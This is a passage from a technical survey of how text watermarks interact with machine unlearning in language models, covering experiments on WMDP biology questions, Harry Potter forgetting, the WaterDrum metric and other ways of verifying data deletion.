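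Wang and colleagues applied both methods to Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. To make the marked forget sets, they had a model rewrite each passage with a watermark, instructing it to keep the meaning and improve clarity and conciseness. The watermarks were a green list with three values of the boost δ and a SynthID-style tournament with two, four or six layers. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, where lower means more forgetting, and on MMLU, the general test of many subjects, where higher is better.

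| Forget set | RMU, biology | RMU, MMLU | NPO, biology | NPO, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.9% | 58.1% | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Original papers | 32.3% | 56.9% | 26.0% | 44.4% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 31.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 45.2% |
| Green list, δ = 4 | 36.5% | 56.3% | 31.2% | 46.8% |
| Green list, δ = 6 | 37.6% | 54.6% | 32.7% | 46.1% |
| SynthID, 2 layers | 32.0% | 56.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
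| SynthID, 4 layers | 32.2% | 56.8% | 26.4% | 45.0% |
| SynthID, 6 layers | 34.7% | 55.1% | 29.5% | 46.0% |

NPO lowers the biology score almost to the level of guessing, but it also lowers the model's MMLU score by nearly 14 points, so part of the drop in biology comes from general damage to the model. RMU leaves the biology score slightly higher than NPO does, but lowers MMLU by only about one point.

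Weak watermarks make hardly any difference with either method, while strong ones leave more knowledge in the model. How serious this is depends on the measure. With RMU and a δ of 6, the biology score still falls by 26 points, compared with 32 for the original papers, but the model keeps about a third of its advantage over guessing instead of a fifth. The strongest green list raises the NPO score by 6.6 points and the RMU score by 5.4. This fits the expectation that NPO is more sensitive to wording, but the 1.2-point difference could easily be chance.

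The formula in the paper adds δ to the red tokens, the reverse of the usual convention, which matters to anyone reproducing the green-list results. If each list holds half the vocabulary, this only swaps the names, but a standard detector would have to look for an excess of red tokens. With unequal lists, the strength of the mark would also change.

### Separating the mark from the rewriting

The marked passages differ from the original papers both because a model rewrote them and because it added a watermark as it did so. To isolate the watermark's effect, one has to compare them with unmarked rewrites. Wang and colleagues' figure for unmarked rewrites with RMU is 31.4 percent.

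The benchmark has 1,273 biology questions, according to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), so the scores correspond to 411 correct answers after unlearning with the original papers and 400 with the unmarked rewrites. Adding the weak green list, with a δ of 2, lowered the count by one more, to 399.

A score near 32 percent on this many questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the difference between two independent scores has one of about 1.8. Models keep 5.1 points more knowledge with a δ of 4 than with the unmarked rewrites, and 6.2 points more with a δ of 6. These gaps are 2.7 and 3.3 standard errors wide, so they are probably real. The gap for six SynthID layers is 3.2 points, or 1.7 standard errors, which is much less convincing. This calculation is rough because it ignores both the shared questions, which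 make comparisons between models more precise, and the variation between training runs, which makes them less precise. The paper has only one score per setting, so it can't be used to estimate the variation between runs.

Even a real effect at high δ may not come from the pattern in the word choices, because a strong boost also ruins the text. One sample at a δ of 6 begins "Peptids is like very important for signal thing" and later repeats the word "job" three times in a sentence. A forget set in this state poorly describes the biology that the model should forget. A better control would apply the same boost but draw a new random green list at every step, ignoring the key. The text would be just as bad but would contain no pattern. If forgetting were impaired equally, the damage to the text would be the cause.

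The SynthID result is also odd because Google's researchers mostly use 30 layers, so six should not harm the prose. Yet Wang and colleagues attribute the drop at six layers to distorted text, and their sample does contain a broken sentence. The cause may be a different implementation, the small model or chance.

For NPO, the paper's tables have no score for unmarked rewrites on the biology questions, so the effect of the mark is harder to isolate there. (Wang and colleagues even state that they ran only RMU on this benchmark, although they report NPO results for it.)

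### Why the wording seems to matter so little

Wang and colleagues attribute the stability to the technical terms in the text. They had a language model pick out the words related to biology, chemistry and disease in each passage, then measured the overlap between two versions as the number of terms they share divided by the number that occur in either. The overlap with the original was 94.5 percent for rewritten text and 92.3 percent for text with a green-list mark. It was still 89.4 percent after they blanked out 30 percent of the tokens at random, presumably because important terms occur more than once. Forgetting got clearly worse only when they blanked out more. RMU made the model forget about as much when they trained on the extracted terms alone as when they used full passages.

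This is good evidence that the terms are sufficient. A watermark can hardly touch them, since entropy is low at a word like "measles".

They also checked whether the models forgot the same things. For each altered forget set, they compared the questions the resulting model missed with those missed by the model unlearned on the original papers. The overlap, measured in the same way, exceeded 93 percent for every type of alteration at the default strengths, well above the roughly 52 percent expected if two models each missed 68 percent of the questions independently. But some of the overlap isn't due to unlearning, because the original model had already missed 460 of the questions, and most of those presumably stayed wrong. A model whose knowledge of biology is disrupted may also default to one letter, and two models that always answer "A" make the same mistakes whatever they have forgotten.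 A count of how often each model chose each letter would show whether this happened.

The benchmark may also be too coarse to detect the effects of differences in wording. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) reports that RMU and NPO work about as well on WMDP with a small random part of the forget set as with all of it. If most of the passages are unnecessary, their exact phrasing probably matters little too. *SHRED* (2026) reports that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the supplied papers. A simple search found a word from the correct answer somewhere in the papers for 92.9 percent of the biology questions, but many of these matches were coincidental. A low WMDP score therefore shows that the model has lost knowledge of a subject, but not that the influence of particular documents is gone, which is what a copyright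 holder would want to know.

Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning depends more on underlying meaning than on surface wording. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that unlearning often removes a fact only in the form used in the forget set, and models can still produce it when the question takes another form. Both findings can be true, because rewording a research paper changes its form much less than turning a question with a written answer into a multiple-choice question does.

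A low score also doesn't mean that the knowledge is permanently gone. Li and colleagues used a method related to RMU to make a model unlearn cybersecurity, then trained it further on cybersecurity text, and its score recovered. It would be useful to know whether knowledge comes back faster after unlearning with a marked forget set.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

The second experiment asks for the removal of specific books. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built a benchmark around a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on the Harry Potter novels. Wang and colleagues applied NPO to it, with β at 0.1. The benchmark tests whether the model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the plot, and whether an outsider can still tell that it trained on the books. For the last of these, the score is

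$$\text{PrivLeak}=100\cdot\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{retrained}}},$$

where $A$ is the probability that a random passage from the books looks less familiar to the model than a random passage it never saw. For a model retrained without the books, $A$ is normally about 0.5. Zero is the ideal score, and a large negative one means that the books still look familiar.

| Forget set | Word-for-word recall | Questions on the books | PrivLeak | Related knowledge kept |
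|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Original books | 0.0 | 1.2 | −42.1 | 57.2 |
| 30% of tokens blanked out | 0.1 | 0.3 | −49.4 | 55.3 |
| Unmarked rewrite | 0.1 | 0.0 | −53.4 | 50.7 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −53.5 | 56.9 |
| SynthID, 4 layers | 0.1 | 1.1 | −48.7 | 56.4 |

Every forget set works almost perfectly on the first two measures, but the reported numbers don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that privacy leakage was also strongly suppressed. If $A$ would be 0.5 for a retrained model, a passage from the books looked more familiar to the model than an unseen one 79 percent of the time before unlearning. This fell to 71 percent with the original books as the forget set, and to 77 percent with either the unmarked rewrite or the green-list version. The original books reduced the leakage by about a quarter, and the rewrites reduced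 it by only 7 percent.

A model can fail to recite a book and still be identified as having trained on it, because recitation requires much stronger memorization than the membership test does. One wrong word is enough to derail a recitation. The membership test uses the least expected words in each passage and can detect a slight familiarity that remains across all the passages. NPO lowers the probability of the words in the forget set. When the forget set is a rewrite, those words differ from the original's, so much of the model's familiarity with the author's own sentences survives.

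Here the rewriting affects the result, and the green list has no further effect. The SynthID version does slightly better than the unmarked rewrite, for no obvious reason. In the last column, the model kept 50.7 points of related knowledge after unlearning with unmarked rewrites and 56.9 with weakly marked ones. A weak watermark is unlikely to protect knowledge, so single runs probably vary by several points. *EvoMU* (2026) also warns that this membership test can give quite different results on different samples of text. The drop in effectiveness from original to rewritten text is plausible and fits how NPO works, but repeated runs are needed to confirm it.

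Poor membership scores are common even with clean data. Lee and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods and found that only one avoided severe leakage.

### Image watermarks designed for forgetting

A watermark designed for the purpose can also make unlearning easier. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with images in *Invisible Watermarks, Visible Gains*. Their watermark uses two neural networks, one that slightly changes a picture to hide a short message in it and another that reads the message back.

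They began with an ordinary watermark of this type and retrained an image classifier from scratch without the forget set. Marking the images in training or in the tests made almost no difference. Next they trained the hiding network in two nested steps. In the inner step, a classifier unlearns the marked forget images while retaining the marked retain images. The outer step adjusts the watermark so that the resulting classifier also forgets the unmarked originals, while keeping the message readable.

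The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, when the classifier had to forget a random tenth of its training images. Each figure is the share of those images that the classifier got wrong after unlearning.

| Method | Without the designed mark | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Further training on the retain set | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Retraining from scratch | 6.8% | 10.0% |

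A model retrained from scratch has never seen the forgotten images, so its error on them should match its error on other new pictures. Sun and colleagues nonetheless count the increase in its error on the forgotten images as better forgetting, as they do for the other methods. But its error on other new pictures also rose, from 8.0 to 9.4 percent, which suggests that the mark made the classifier somewhat worse in general. The target for the other two methods is the ordinary retrained model's 6.8 percent error on the forgotten images. The designed mark did help, since it moved both methods closer to that target, but a higher error would not always be an improvement.

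This result doesn't carry over to the text watermarks in use today. The image mark helps because an optimizer shaped it for a particular unlearning task. A text watermark's pattern comes from a secret key and is unrelated to what a developer may later want to remove.

### When the model learned from the marked copy

The reverse of the case Wang and colleagues tested is harder for a copyright holder. Suppose a publisher puts marked rewordings of its articles online, a developer trains on them, and the publisher later demands their removal. If the developer no longer has the crawled copy, it may use the publisher's unmarked originals for unlearning. The biology and Harry Potter experiments don't cover this case, because their models never learned a mark.

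NPO could even strengthen the trace. In the example of the four weather words, a green list raised "overcast" to 57 percent and "gloomy" to 29, and cut "gray" to 13. If a model has learned these frequencies and the original article has "gray" at that position, NPO lowers the probability of "gray", say to 5 percent. If the other words gain the lost probability in proportion to their frequencies, "overcast" rises to 62 percent, and the combined share of the two green words rises from 86 to 94. The model is then less likely to repeat the article but more likely to show the watermark. Real updates affect many contexts at once and may also blur the pattern, so only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

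RMU would probably destroy the trace in texts on the forgotten subject, where the model no longer produces sensible predictions. But if the watermark has a short context window, the model also learns its token preferences after everyday phrases that occur in texts on any subject. The retain loss trains the model to process texts on other subjects exactly as before, which protects what it learned from the watermark. This would fit the *Watermark Basins* finding that the trace is largely separate from the subject matter.

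The closest evidence is about unlearning facts rather than watermarks. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) trained models on invented biographies and then made them unlearn some of the facts, using either the exact training sentences or new wordings. In one dataset, the models had to unlearn 100 of 862 facts about fictitious people. Models that had seen each fact in several wordings were easier to unlearn from than models that had seen only one. Models trained on a single wording also depended more on that wording to recall the fact. After training on one wording, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer a probability of 0.95 in the training sentence and 0.47 in a new one, compared with 0.92 and 0.68 after training on several wordings.

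Different wordings of a fact all contain that fact, so unlearning one can weaken the rest. A watermark is a pattern of word choices, which an unmarked copy of the article lacks even though it contains the same facts. Wu and colleagues also found that a fact is harder to remove when it appears in a passage with other facts that the model should keep, and a watermark is spread through every sentence.

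Researchers could test this directly by training one model on marked articles, then having it unlearn them in separate runs with the marked copy, an unmarked rewrite and the originals. They would need to compare each result with a model retrained without the articles, because other text in the retain set may carry the same key, and some trace of the mark would then be legitimate. A mark in the training text could also be used to measure forgetting, which is the idea behind a method called WaterDrum. For now, a developer who still has the exact copy used in training has good reason to unlearn with it and leave the mark in. A weak mark did not measurably impair forgetting on the biology questions, while replacing the original sentences of the Harry Potter books left more of them recognizable.

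## Using watermarks to measure how much a model has forgotten

A developer who has run an unlearning method needs to know how much the forget set still influences the model. Most measures are based on performance, so the method counts as a success if the model can no longer continue the deleted text or answer questions about it. But a model that never saw a text may still do well on it because it learned from similar ones. *WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two news agencies, Reuters and *The Straits Times*, that reported on the same football match. If only Reuters asks for deletion, the model should still be able to give the result.

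An unlearned model should produce what a model retrained without the text would produce, and this target varies from text to text. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares three models' answers to a question about an invented author. The original model named the book it had learned about, the retrained model made up another title, and a collapsed model wrote "keen keen keen". An unlearning method that aims for answers to which the original model assigns low probability would favor the gibberish over the retrained model's answer. To know the target for certain, the developer would have to retrain the model, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

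### How WaterDrum works

WaterDrum measures the owner's mark instead of the model's performance:

1. Each owner has a language model rephrase its documents with a watermark, using a key that no other owner has.
2. The developer trains a model on all the marked documents together.
3. An owner prompts the model with the openings of its own documents and scores the answers with its key.
4. After a deletion request, the owner repeats the test. The score before unlearning counts as 1, and a model that never saw the documents should score about 0.

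The underlying watermark is *Waterfall*, which Lau, Niu and colleagues (2024) designed for large numbers of owners. At each step, the key and the preceding few tokens determine a random order of the whole vocabulary. The program then adds a wave, such as a sine curve, to the logits in that order:

$$\ell'_t(v)=\ell_t(v)+\kappa\,\phi(\pi_t(v)).$$

Here $\pi_t(v)$ is the place of token $v$ in the shuffled order, $\phi$ is the wave and $\kappa$ sets the strength. Tokens near a crest become more likely and tokens near a trough less likely. If the wave took only the values +1 and −1, the scheme would be a green list with half the vocabulary and a boost of $2\kappa$.

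To score a text, the detector looks up the place of each token $w_t$ in its shuffled order and averages the wave's height there:

$$q=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi(\pi_t(w_t)).$$

In unmarked text, the tokens fall evenly along the wave, so the highs and lows cancel out. The same happens with another owner's key, which produces different shuffles. Lau and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on abstracts carrying up to 100 owners' marks. About 100 answers of 100 tokens each were enough to detect an owner's mark with an AUC of 1.

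### Four requirements

Lu and colleagues set out what a useful measure of unlearning has to do. It should be separable, meaning that it can tell whether a document still influences a model. Let $M(d)$ be the score of a retrained model's answer to a prompt from document $d$, using the key of that document's owner. For a random document $d_r$ from the retain set and a random document $d_f$ from the forget set,

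$$\Pr\bigl[M(d_r)>M(d_f)\bigr]\approx 1.$$

This probability is the AUC.

A calibrated measure also shows how much of the forget set is left. Suppose that the developer retrains a model on the retain set plus $k$ random documents from a forget set of $n$. The average score $\bar M_k$ over the whole forget set should then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar M_k]\propto \frac{k}{n},$$

so it should be zero when none of the documents were in the training data, and half the original value when half of them were.

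The other two requirements are practical. To be feasible, the measure must work without a retrained model and use only the answers of the model being tested, since owners usually can't see its probabilities. To be robust, it must stay separable and calibrated when the retain set contains texts similar to the deleted ones.

### Tests on 8,000 abstracts

To test these requirements, Lu and colleagues collected 8,000 abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, 400 from each of 20 subject areas. Each area stands for one owner. Llama 2, the model used in the main tests, had not been pretrained on the abstracts because they appeared after its release.

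In the main tests, one owner asks for 400 abstracts to be deleted from the model. In some versions, another owner holds copies of those abstracts, either exact or paraphrased by GPT-4, and wants them kept. The tests compare WaterDrum with other metrics, including ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording reappears in the same order, and KnowMem, which applies ROUGE-L to answers about the text. The table gives the AUC for models retrained without the forget set.

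| Copies in the retain set | ROUGE-L | KnowMem | WaterDrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.334 | 0.492 | 0.957 |
| Paraphrased | 0.960 | 0.450 | 0.963 |
| None | 0.974 | 0.491 | 0.965 |

WaterDrum clearly outperformed ROUGE-L only when there were exact copies. Its lead was larger on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. ROUGE-L's score there fell from 0.908 without copies to 0.798 with paraphrased copies and 0.510 with exact copies, while WaterDrum's stayed between 0.926 and 0.954.

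The comparison with exact copies gives WaterDrum an advantage, though. Lu and colleagues tested it on models trained on watermarked text, where each owner's key had produced a different rewording, so the copies were no longer exact. They tested the other measures on models trained on unmarked text, where the copies were identical. When they used watermarked training text for every measure, ROUGE-L's AUC with "exact" copies of the abstracts rose from 0.334 to 0.979, slightly above WaterDrum's. Rewording the copies differently was therefore enough to make them separable, and WaterDrum's detector gave no further improvement.

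WaterDrum's main advantage is calibration. Lu and colleagues retrained models with 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent of the forget set, then fitted a straight line through zero to each measure's scores. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit. The membership test in the table compares evidence that the model was trained on the forgotten texts with the same kind of evidence for unseen texts.

| Copies in the retain set | ROUGE-L | KnowMem | Membership test | WaterDrum | ROUGE-L with a retrained model |
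|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −37 | −498 | −286 | 0.987 | 0.923 |
| Paraphrased | 0.693 | −277 | −15 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| None | 0.650 | −253 | 0.677 | 0.963 | 0.998 |

The large negative $R^2$ values exaggerate how poor the measures are, because the fitted line has to pass through zero. A measure that rises in a perfectly straight line from 0.9 with none of the forget set to 1.0 with all of it has no noise, but its $R^2$ is about −230. The last column shows the results after correcting the starting point by subtracting the score of a retrained model. With this correction, ROUGE-L is about as well calibrated as WaterDrum. WaterDrum doesn't need this correction because its watermark score for a model that never saw the text is known in advance to be close to zero.

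WaterDrum is also fast. Marking 1,000 items from TOFU took 10 seconds, and checking 1,000 answers took about 3 seconds on an ordinary processor. Retraining on TOFU took about an hour and a half, and the developer would have to repeat it for every deletion request.

Not every watermark works for this purpose. Lu and colleagues had to adapt two schemes, a green list and SynthID-Text, to rephrase existing documents for many owners. The adapted green list was very well calibrated, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, but its AUC was only 0.871. The adapted SynthID-Text had an AUC of 0.549, barely better than guessing, perhaps because student models learn watermarks with long windows poorly.

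In the main experiments, Llama-2-7B made 20 passes over the abstracts and was then prompted with the first 50 tokens of each. After so much repetition, the model may recite long stretches of marked text. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, 59 tokens were enough to find the mark in 90 percent of the answers. In a model that saw each document once among trillions of tokens, the trace would be far weaker, and the owner might have no usable starting score.

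### What the scores show about unlearning methods

Lu and colleagues plotted each unlearned model's score on the forget set against its score on the retain set. Ideally, the forget score is 0 and the retain score stays near 1. None of the four methods they tested on the abstracts came close to this.

KL minimization and the task-vector method removed the forget set's mark very well, but they also removed much of the retain set's. KL minimization trains the model to do badly on the forget set while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

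The other two methods kept more of the retain set's mark but also left much of the forget set's. One trains the model for another pass on the retain set. The other, SCRUB, alternates between training on the retain set and pushing the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. Both also lose much of their speed advantage over retraining, because a few passes over a large retain set can take almost as long. The pattern was similar when three or five of the 20 owners asked for deletion. The comparison didn't include NPO or RMU.

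These scores are harder to interpret after unlearning than in the calibration tests, where each document was either in the training set or not. An unlearning method weakens the influence of every document to some degree, and may weaken the mark more than the model's knowledge of the facts. A score of 0.3 after unlearning therefore means that the mark is as strong as in a model trained on about 30 percent of the documents, not that 30 percent of them are still in the model.

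### Losing the mark without losing the content

A watermark is in the wording of a document, but the owner may care more about the information in it. Suppose a developer has an unmarked model paraphrase a publisher's articles, then retrains with the paraphrases in place of the originals. The new model could answer questions about every article even though the publisher's watermark would be gone.

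Lu and colleagues reply that WaterDrum measures whether the influence of particular data has been removed, not whether knowledge has been removed. If another owner's copy stays in the training set, the facts in it should stay in the model too. For concept removal, they recommend metrics based on the model's answers to questions, such as KnowMem. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) makes the same distinction between concept removal and "data untraining".

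The experiments with duplicates show that a model can lose an owner's watermark and still write much the same things when prompted with the openings of that owner's texts. Lu and colleagues retrained a model without one owner's abstracts but with another owner's paraphrases of them, then prompted it with the openings of both versions. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the answers to the two versions had an average similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.67 for answers about different abstracts in the same subject area. With exact copies instead of paraphrases, the similarity was 0.96.

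This is the correct result when the second owner has a right to keep its copy in the model. But the mark would also disappear if the developer had made the paraphrases to get around the deletion request. An owner can't distinguish the two cases from the score alone and would also need to know what is in the new training set.

Conversely, a method such as RMU may remove the facts but leave traces of the watermark in everyday phrases. The watermark's pattern also stays in the model when an owner withdraws only some documents, because the rest were marked with the same key. Giving each batch of documents its own key would help, but each key would then mark less text.

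The mark can also fade without any unlearning. In *Leave No TRACE*, a model fine-tuned on marked text was trained further on 2.94 million unmarked samples. The p-value for the mark rose from $2.2\times10^{-94}$ to $2.6\times10^{-36}$, which corresponds to a drop from about 20.6 to 12.5 standard deviations above chance, or roughly 40 percent. An owner who saw such a drop after a deletion request might think the developer had removed much of the data, when it had only trained the model on more data.

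In *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), the auditor first measures how much the scores vary between independent training runs and after routine updates, then counts only a larger change as evidence of deletion. The auditor also validates the measure once against exact retraining, but doesn't retrain for every request. The same precautions would suit WaterDrum.

### Hiding the mark or the knowledge

Training against a mark can nearly remove it. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) studied a different kind of mark, which a student model picks up from a teacher's ratings of its answers instead of from text. One version survived ordinary further training, but training designed to remove it cut the effect to 7.2 percentage points, and reinforcement learning against it cut the effect to 1.8. With WaterDrum, the developer doesn't have the owner's key, so it can't target the mark as precisely.

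A developer can also leave the model as it is and change only the answers. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some unlearning methods only add an instruction to the prompt or alter how the program picks tokens. Anyone with full access to the model can undo these changes and recover the information. An owner who sees only the answers can't tell whether the developer has removed the information or is hiding it.

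Lu and colleagues tested a trick of this kind, in which the developer intercepts questions close to the deleted texts and answers them from an unmarked source. The owner asked new questions on the same subject, probability theory, so that the developer could not recognize them from the deleted abstracts. The developer had to intercept about 70 percent of these questions to push the score down to 0.2. Lu and colleagues argue that real unlearning might be more attractive than intercepting so many. But questions about probability theory are a tiny part of a general chatbot's traffic, so intercepting most of them could be a very small burden.

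The owner can cheat too, by reporting a higher score than it measured. Lu and colleagues propose that a trusted third party run the test with the owner's key, on questions both sides have agreed to. Ordinary watermarks on a chatbot's output are a smaller problem. When the developer marked the model's answers with its own key, WaterDrum's AUC fell from 0.964 to between 0.923 and 0.955, depending on the watermarking scheme.

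Even an accurate watermark score near zero measures only what the model writes. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* cites work that recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by training the model on harmless data or data similar to what was forgotten, in one case with a single training step. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that some models passed tests of their answers but still held "residual knowledge" in their internal representations, and argues that auditors need access to those representations.

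Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove a more general limit. A model can pass one standard measure of memorization and completely fail another, and vice versa, so a claim that a model has forgotten something is incomplete unless the measure is specified. In their experiments on fine-tuned language models, no audit detected every leak they had planted. WaterDrum wasn't designed to overcome this limit, so an owner who wants content removed should also question the model about it and check whether a little further training brings it back.

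### The need to mark data before training

WaterDrum can't measure the influence of documents that were unmarked when the model learned from them, which rules out nearly everything in today's training sets. Lu and colleagues expect this limitation to shrink, because owners can mark new documents and demand that developers use marked versions of old ones in the next model. That demand is realistic for a company that fine-tunes a model on a few partners' data, but less so for a web archive with millions of owners, where copies of the unmarked originals would also keep circulating.

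Marking also has drawbacks. Waterfall rephrases every document, so Lau and colleagues advise caution with poems and other works whose value lies in their style. Lu and colleagues didn't check the rephrased abstracts for factual accuracy. Training on marked text hardly changed how strongly models preferred correct answers to wrong ones on TOFU. But Wang and colleagues found that strongly marked forget sets left more knowledge in the model, so a strong mark could distort the measurement.

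In 2026, Lu, Pan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, turned the idea into an unlearning method called DareU. They decided against watermarks because all the training data would need marking in advance. DareU instead trains a classifier to guess which owner's data most influenced an answer, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that the classifier doesn't attribute to the owner who wants deletion. In the example of the invented author, the original model's answer had an attribution score of 0.9998 and the retrained model's had 0.0061. The gibberish scored higher than the retrained model's answer, at 0.2824, so this objective doesn't favor a ruined model. But a model trained to lower such a score may learn to avoid attribution without forgetting the data, so the developer needs a different measure to check the result.

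### Planted triggers and other ways to verify deletion

Before WaterDrum, researchers had used planted triggers to verify deletion from image classifiers. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) explains that a user adds a secret pattern to some of their pictures and gives them a wrong label. A model trained on these pictures learns to give that label whenever it sees the pattern. If the developer deletes the user's data, the pattern should no longer produce that label.

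Suppose there are ten possible labels, and a model without the trigger gives the planted one to 10 percent of the test pictures. Among 30 pictures with the pattern, about three should get that label by chance. The probability of twelve or more is about 1.5 in 100,000, so that result would be strong evidence that the data still influences the model.

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), which proposed such a test, notes that honest developers can also use it to find bugs in their deletion software and to check how well an approximate unlearning method works. They can assign the planted pictures to a special "outlier" label that the finished product never uses, so that the trigger does not harm ordinary predictions.

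A trigger produces a clear signal because it teaches the model a deliberate mistake, but someone who inspects the data may notice the wrong labels. *TruVRF* (2024) warns that standard defenses against malicious triggers may also remove these triggers. The trigger would then disappear while the rest of the user's data still influenced the model. A text watermark is spread across every sentence and needs no wrong labels, so it is harder to filter out and represents more of the document. Neither method can show that the model has forgotten what it learned from the unmarked features of the data.

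*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tests the unlearning method instead of one finished model. The auditor randomly chooses which batches of data go into the forget set, runs the training and the unlearning, and then guesses from the resulting model which batches those were. If the method works well, about half of the guesses should be right. A reliably higher share gives a statistical lower bound on how much information the method leaves behind. The auditor doesn't need to mark the data, but has to repeat the training and unlearning many times, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

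An outsider usually can't run such an audit. According to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), even retraining from scratch doesn't prove deletion to someone who sees only the finished model, so developers need to deliberately build in evidence of it. A watermark can supply some of that evidence if the owner recorded a clear signal before the deletion request and finds none afterwards. The owner still has to trust that the tested model is the one everybody else uses.
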